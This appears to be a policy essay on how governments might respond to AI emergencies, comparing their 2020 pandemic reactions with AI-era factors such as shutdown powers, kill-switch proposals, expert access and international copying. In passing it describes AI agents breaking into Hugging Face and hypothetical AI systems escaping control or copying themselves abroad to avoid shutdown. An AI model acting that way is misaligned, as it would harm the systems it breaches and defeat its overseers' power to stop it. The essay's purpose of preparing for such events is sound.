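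Britain is adding to its options for an AI emergency. *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October by the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), reported that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 software flaws in 18 departments. The government was also developing plans for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan called these measures "the first steps". The statement came 83 days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

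A state that has the means to respond to an emergency may still be slow to use them. In November a House of Lords committee found Britain "underprepared" for "potentially catastrophic risks" and said the government "appears complacent" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee was worried about Russia, China and Iran, but AI-run attacks would test many of the same defences.

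In 2020 a weak state with few doctors and a small civil service could still close every school by announcing it, but an AI emergency offers few measures that are both drastic and easy. One is to block a particular AI service. Italy's data protection authority came close to this in 2023, when its privacy order led OpenAI to make ChatGPT unavailable in the country for about four weeks. A block of this kind would stop residents from using the service but would not protect them from an attacker abroad.

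The other is to cut the country off from the internet, as many governments have done during protests and Iraq has done to stop cheating in school exams. This needs little administrative skill where the state controls the main connections. It might keep out an attacker who has not yet got in, but it would not stop programs already running inside the country. It would also cut off banks and hospitals that depend on foreign services.

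The mechanism behind the 2020 pattern therefore carries over only in part. High-capacity states might again postpone drastic orders while they try something narrower. But weak states would have less chance to act before them, and for most AI emergencies they may have no useful measure. High capacity is more likely to go with a fast response than it was for school closures, much as it did for testing.

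### What governments could not improvise

In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which capabilities a government would need in an AI crisis and which it could find at short notice. They borrowed their method from defence planning. Planners list what the state must be able to do and test the list against many different scenarios, instead of ranking threats by likelihood.

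They began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each kind they chose three features that a scenario either has or lacks. For cyberattacks, these were whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few actors had the dangerous capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The researchers looked for scenarios across all eight combinations of features so that the most familiar threat would not dominate. They collected 28 scenarios.

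In their scheme, a capability is an action applied to a target, such as containing a model that is already in use. They listed 65 and rated each against a scenario. They first judged whether the capability meets a need, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then scored its effect and its side effects from 1 to 3.

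Each government can then apply its own rule. A cautious government might count the scenarios in which a capability scores at least 2 for effect and at most 2 for side effects. Another might count only the scenarios in which the capability changes the course of the crisis.

The researchers had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did the rating themselves. They judged that governments could not improvise most of these capabilities in time. Existing institutions could meet some needs in biological and cyber crises, but far fewer if an AI system escaped control. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once.

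If that is right, a state with most of the necessary capabilities could still fail. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each of 12 capabilities ready, it would have all 12 only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). In reality the chances are not independent, because a well-run state tends to be good at several things together. Its chance of having all 12 is therefore higher, which is another reason to expect capacity to help.

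Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule, so Mengesha and colleagues suggest that a government could start on both before deciding how much risk it accepts. This result is less informative than it seems, because "mobilising institutions" is broad enough to apply to nearly any crisis, and a rule that counts scenarios favours broad capabilities. When the rule counted only capabilities that changed the outcome, mobilisation qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed system qualified in 32%, the most of any capability.

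The practical advice is still worth following despite this objection because it requires few resources. The advice is for governments to name a lead body for each type of crisis and check in advance which contacts at AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators would answer. Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026, but it has not yet made one body responsible for working out what AI crises would require across departments. The method doesn't cover when a government should act, so it can give a slow government better means to respond without making it respond faster.

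### Preparing for the last emergency

Evidence is mixed on whether experience with earlier outbreaks made governments react faster in 2020, and few governments have any experience of an AI emergency. The 2026 incidents gave American and European officials some practice in dealing with companies that came forward after an attack had ended. That practice is useful but could mislead them, because the next emergency may start with a company that does not know what its system is doing or has reasons to keep quiet.

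Britain's influenza plan shows that a government can prepare carefully for the wrong event. Mengesha and colleagues give a second example from the United States, where 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios of the mid-2000s involved terrorism. Officials used the scenarios to list the capabilities the country needed, and the scenarios kept shaping that list long after the threats had changed.

The usual ways of ranking risks can also leave out AI. Britain's national assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and risks with an estimated probability below one in 100,000 a year. Its risk register treats AI as a chronic problem rather than a possible sudden crisis.

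China instead fitted AI into a system it already had for other disasters and had built up after SARS. The law behind that system divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for signs of an emergency, response, and rebuilding. The national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", as Zhang and colleagues describe. Guidelines issued that September apply the four phases to generative AI services and recommend that providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. China also requires many public-facing AI services to register and pass a security assessment before release, so officials would at least know whom to contact.

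This probably helps by giving officials a familiar routine for an unfamiliar event. But the guidelines mostly tell companies what to do, and Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic AI risks underdeveloped. They propose that developers state beforehand which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. They compare this to building codes that prevent fires rather than fire escapes, so it would do little to speed up the official response once an emergency had begun. The four-phase system was also in force at the end of 2019, and China sealed off Wuhan 23 days after notifying the WHO of the first cluster.

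Drills are the obvious substitute for experience. In *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, uses the White House office that Congress created for pandemics as a model. Its duties include running exercises, clarifying which agency does what and advising the president directly. Wasil also notes limits to the comparison. Scientists understand viruses much better than they understand advanced AI models, and pandemics resemble one another more than AI emergencies do, so one AI drill would teach less about the next emergency. Drills also help only if somebody has to act on the findings. Britain's exercise based on MERS produced a list of useful actions that nobody carried out.

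### Specialists on the companies' payroll

Most epidemiologists who advised governments in 2020 worked for universities and public agencies, and closing schools did not threaten their employers' business. Many of the people who best understand an advanced AI model work for the company that built it. In June the warning about Anthropic's models came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor. In July much of what the public learned about OpenAI's agents came from investigators whom OpenAI had let in. Both sources may have been right, but a minister would have had few ways to check.

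The 2020 studies linked influential civil servants and routine consultation of outside experts to later closures, perhaps because officials want proportionate measures while politicians fear blame for doing too little. The same division seems to have appeared in June, when politicians ordered a shutdown that the security specialist Katie Moussouris thought disproportionate. One case is weak evidence, but nothing about AI suggests that specialists would stop asking for evidence, and companies' own specialists have an extra reason to ask for more.

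In Europe, countries with a separate health ministry or a medically trained minister closed schools when they had fewer cases. A public AI institute could similarly give the government specialists whom developers do not pay. Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 of them and was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October. Narayan told Parliament that ministers "cannot rely solely on the companies", but also described weeks of work with the developers and the US government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models. An institute that has to negotiate for access may lose it when a company wants to hide a problem.

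A separate health ministry may have helped by giving health its own voice in the cabinet, but an AI institute has no seat there. Chatham House recommends giving the institutes formal duties in a crisis and placing their staff closer to political leaders. Britain has gone some way towards this with an AI taskforce that reports to the prime minister. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, co-chaired the scientific advisory group in March 2020, so he knows how advice can reach a prime minister too late. The evidence that separate ministries helped was thin even in 2020, so it is only a reasonable guess that bringing institutes closer to leaders would speed up the response to an AI emergency.

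Two years earlier, Wasil and colleagues made many suggestions on expert access for the United States. They considered how the federal government would notice three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system that escapes control while speeding up AI research, the theft of a model by a foreign state, and a public model that helps people make biological weapons. They recommended regular interviews with developers' staff, perhaps monthly at the three to five leading companies, and a hotline whose operators could recognise an AI emergency. They also recommended a dedicated emergency unit and government auditors inside the companies, modelled on the inspectors who work at nuclear plants. In the first emergency, they thought the government would have to halt development, secure the model and assemble experts within 48 hours.

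Wasil and colleagues counted on a 2023 executive order that required developers to report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. State laws replace part of it. California has required incident reports since January 2026, and New York will require them from January 2027. An executive order of June 2026 also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

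The government also showed in June that it could stop the distribution of a model within a day, though its order did not require Anthropic to halt development. The outside auditors that six companies have promised to hire by the end of December come closest to the proposed inspectors, but the companies will choose and pay them, whereas a resident inspector at a nuclear plant works for the regulator.

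### Fewer people to persuade

The European studies linked public trust to later closures. The usual explanation is that a trusted government can advise people where others must order them, which matters when millions of people have to change how they live. To shut down a model or a data centre, a government needs the cooperation of a few firms, and it matters little whether the public would have followed advice. The third premise therefore mostly fails for emergencies that call for this kind of shutdown.

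It holds better for a wave of cyberattacks, where thousands of organisations have to install software fixes and check their own systems. This autumn, Britain's cyber agency could advise them but not compel them. If organisations reliably followed such advice, a government could reasonably put off compulsory rules, as trusted governments did in 2020. But the relevant trust is managers' trust in the cyber agency, and surveys that ask whether most people can be trusted measure that poorly.

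Relations between governments and AI companies may have a similar effect. In June, officials only had to ask OpenAI to limit a release, but they used the law against Anthropic. A government that expects companies to cooperate has less reason to prepare formal powers, so it would react slowly if one refused.

Public trust would still matter after a shutdown, because people who lost a service they rely on would have to take officials' word that the danger was real, without anything like the daily count of COVID-19 cases. A minister who doubts the public would believe this might wait for visible victims before ordering one.

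### Blame, costs and the 2026 elections

The best explanation for democracies' earlier school closures in 2020 is that elected leaders feared blame for deaths. In an AI emergency, voters can also blame the developer. After the break-in at Hugging Face, most of the criticism fell on OpenAI, and California sued the company. If voters do blame the developer, a leader who waits would be blamed less than one who left schools open during an epidemic. But a leader who shuts down a widely used service over a false alarm would take all the blame.

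The costs also fall on different groups. School closures spread the burden over millions of families who had no organisation to speak for them, while withdrawing a model costs a single company a great deal at once, and that company has lawyers and lobbyists. The countries that host the leading developers carry most of this cost and hold most of the power to act. A government elsewhere would lose less from a shutdown and might welcome one, but it would have no authority to order it because the developers are outside its jurisdiction.

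In June the US government imposed large losses on an American company, Anthropic, within a day, which complicates this argument. The government had quarrelled with Anthropic before, so the episode may show only that governments act quickly against companies they dislike. It does at least count against carrying over the finding that Republican governors were slower than Democratic ones to impose distancing in 2020, since a Republican administration made the fastest binding decision of 2026.

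The US elections of November 2026 were the first large test of whether voters care about AI. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, describes AI as a newly prominent issue on which candidates of both parties campaigned. They talked about job losses, utility bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. These harms develop slowly, so a politician can promise to deal with them over a full term. The campaigns therefore give little evidence of whether voters would punish a leader who reacted three days late to a cyberattack.

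According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favour more safety rules did well. That may reassure politicians who fear the industry's money. But these results depend partly on which races the groups entered and which party they backed, in a year that went strongly to the Democrats.

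According to the same analysis, strong AI legislation is much more likely than before, although it would need President Trump's signature. The elections might therefore affect a later emergency mainly through laws passed beforehand. During an emergency, fear of blame could make leaders react faster or slower, depending on whether voters can already see the harm.

### Nobody to copy

Governments probably copied one another in March 2020. That required one government to move first, with a measure that others could adopt. Both conditions are doubtful for AI. The US and China host most of the leading developers and together outspend the rest of the world on AI. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that neither country has much reason to accept international limits on its industry, because each sees AI as a contest with the other.

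They were writing in March 2026, and in June the United States did act against one of its own companies. Other governments did not need to follow, because the order took effect everywhere. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence* points out that it cut Britain off from the two models without warning. NEPIC, an industry association in north-east England, is concerned about businesses that lose a tool overnight. The same event shows that the first government to act may be the only one that needs to. If the host government hesitates, the others have no example to follow and usually lack the power to act in its place.

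Governments seem more likely to copy each other when they pass laws before an emergency. California adopted its reporting law in September 2025, and New York adopted a similar one three months later. Zhang and colleagues find that the EU, these two states and Chinese regulators have arrived at similar ideas about testing for dangerous capabilities. As with school closures, this could be copying or separate reactions to the same advice, and either one takes months.

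Chatham House proposes drafting agreements before anyone needs them, so that they are easier to adopt quickly. Its example is an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. American officials had drafted limits on a group of refrigerant gases years before governments were ready to accept them in 2016, and the draft shortened the negotiations. But that diplomacy took years, so it may be a poor guide to a crisis that lasts days. The same paper also recommends teams of technical experts from allied countries, which might help sooner because they would not have to wait for a treaty.

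### Powers agreed in advance

Taiwan and South Korea entered 2020 with laws that let officials act at once. Their experience is better evidence for preparing in advance than any correlation in the statistical studies. The US order of June 2026 was also quick because it used an existing export law. Governments without such powers must pass a law, ask a court or rely on companies to cooperate.

In Britain, for example, the government lacked the powers to respond to an AI-enabled disaster, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, according to TIME's report on a study by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* dates the study to 25 September 2025. The think tank wanted officials to be able to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to AI models in an emergency. These powers suit a country with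 few leading developers, because they apply to companies that do business there.

In 2026 some members of Parliament proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to also let a minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems running in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency" (ControlAI, *Alex Sobel's amendment*). Supporters had in mind a system that threatened lives, essential services or national security (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). Tim Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net" (ITPro, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*).

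The government rejected the call for a kill switch on 11 September. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack by rogue AI*, quotes the Cabinet Office's reply that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off". The government argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little while the same system remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC. This is a good argument against blocking access to a foreign model, but a weaker one against Sobel's amendment, which also covers systems running in British data centres. The power to shut down a dangerous agent in one of those data centres would matter a great deal, at least until the agent had copied itself abroad.

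Ministers have not rejected every new power. A week before the refusal, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Later regulations would set out the details. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Powers to investigate would help officials find out sooner what had happened, but would not stop a system that was still doing harm.

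One objection to all such powers is that governments will misuse them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, warns that the October amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. Governments could also punish a company by switching off its product. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?* mentions that a US federal judge found one government action in this field was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech.

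The risk remains even if legislators refuse to act. In June, US officials improvised with a law written for another purpose and published neither the order nor their evidence. A law written for AI emergencies could require publication, a time limit and court review. Chatham House calls for judicial limits and transparency of this kind. Britain entered the Second World War with emergency laws designed to be reversible and to remain under Parliament's control, according to a University of Exeter account of work by Paul Mason, an honorary fellow there. Mason argues that a democracy must design its emergency powers in peacetime. In 1939, though, the British public was more deferential and the government could control much of what people read.

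False alarms are the harder problem, especially if powers take effect automatically. Suppose officials receive 500 serious reports a year and one of them is a real emergency. A trigger that catches 95% of emergencies but also reacts to 1% of the other reports would produce about five false alarms for each real emergency. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises with any rare event, and a better trigger reduces it only gradually.

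A mistaken shutdown could do wide damage. A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial technology, notes that a national order may reach only one part of a system whose other parts run abroad. Officials who don't know which services depend on which machines may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system on and disabling much more than necessary. Businesses would need to map these dependencies before an emergency, and few governments can do it for them.

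Both difficulties suggest using different rules for different measures. A trigger could safely start minor steps that officials can undo, such as demanding data, calling the developer or pausing one service for a few hours. A named person should decide on anything larger, under rules that set how long the order lasts and who reviews it. This would not remove the hesitation that delayed Britain in March 2020, because somebody would still have to risk being wrong. But it would settle beforehand who decides, and would get them the relevant facts sooner.

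### The verdict on each factor

The table rates the evidence that each factor was linked to how fast governments reacted in 2020, and gives a judgement on whether the link should hold in an AI emergency. The judgements about AI are informed guesses, since few of them can be tested against the incidents of 2026.

| Factor | Evidence from 2020 | Likely mechanism | Does it carry over? | Can a government change it beforehand? |
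|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capacity | Fairly strong for later closures and earlier testing, with conflicting results in poorer countries | Able states had narrower measures to try first | Partly. Able states may again delay drastic orders, but weak states have few drastic measures, so capacity should help overall | Slowly, though naming a lead body is quick |
| Formal plans | Moderate, and linked to delay or to no difference | Some plans advised waiting | Yes, as a warning that a plan's content matters more than its existence | Yes |
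| Earlier outbreaks | Mixed | Public memory, practised staff and new laws | Weakly, because few governments have relevant experience | Only through drills and laws |
| Public trust | Moderate, for later closures in Europe | Advice could replace orders | Hardly for orders to a few firms, somewhat for advice to many organisations | Very little |
| Influential officials and advisers | Moderate, for later closures | Preference for proportionate measures | Probably, and company specialists may add to the delay | Yes |
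| Dedicated ministry or trained minister | Weak, for earlier closures in Europe | A direct voice in the cabinet | Plausibly, if an AI institute has formal duties and its own access to models | Yes |
| Elections and parties | Mixed across countries, better within Brazil and the United States | Fear of blame against the cost of acting | Yes for the mechanism, but its direction is uncertain | No |
| Copying | Fairly strong, though hard to separate from a shared epidemic | Learning from others and fear of lagging behind | Hardly during an emergency, better for laws passed beforehand | Partly, through agreements drafted in advance |
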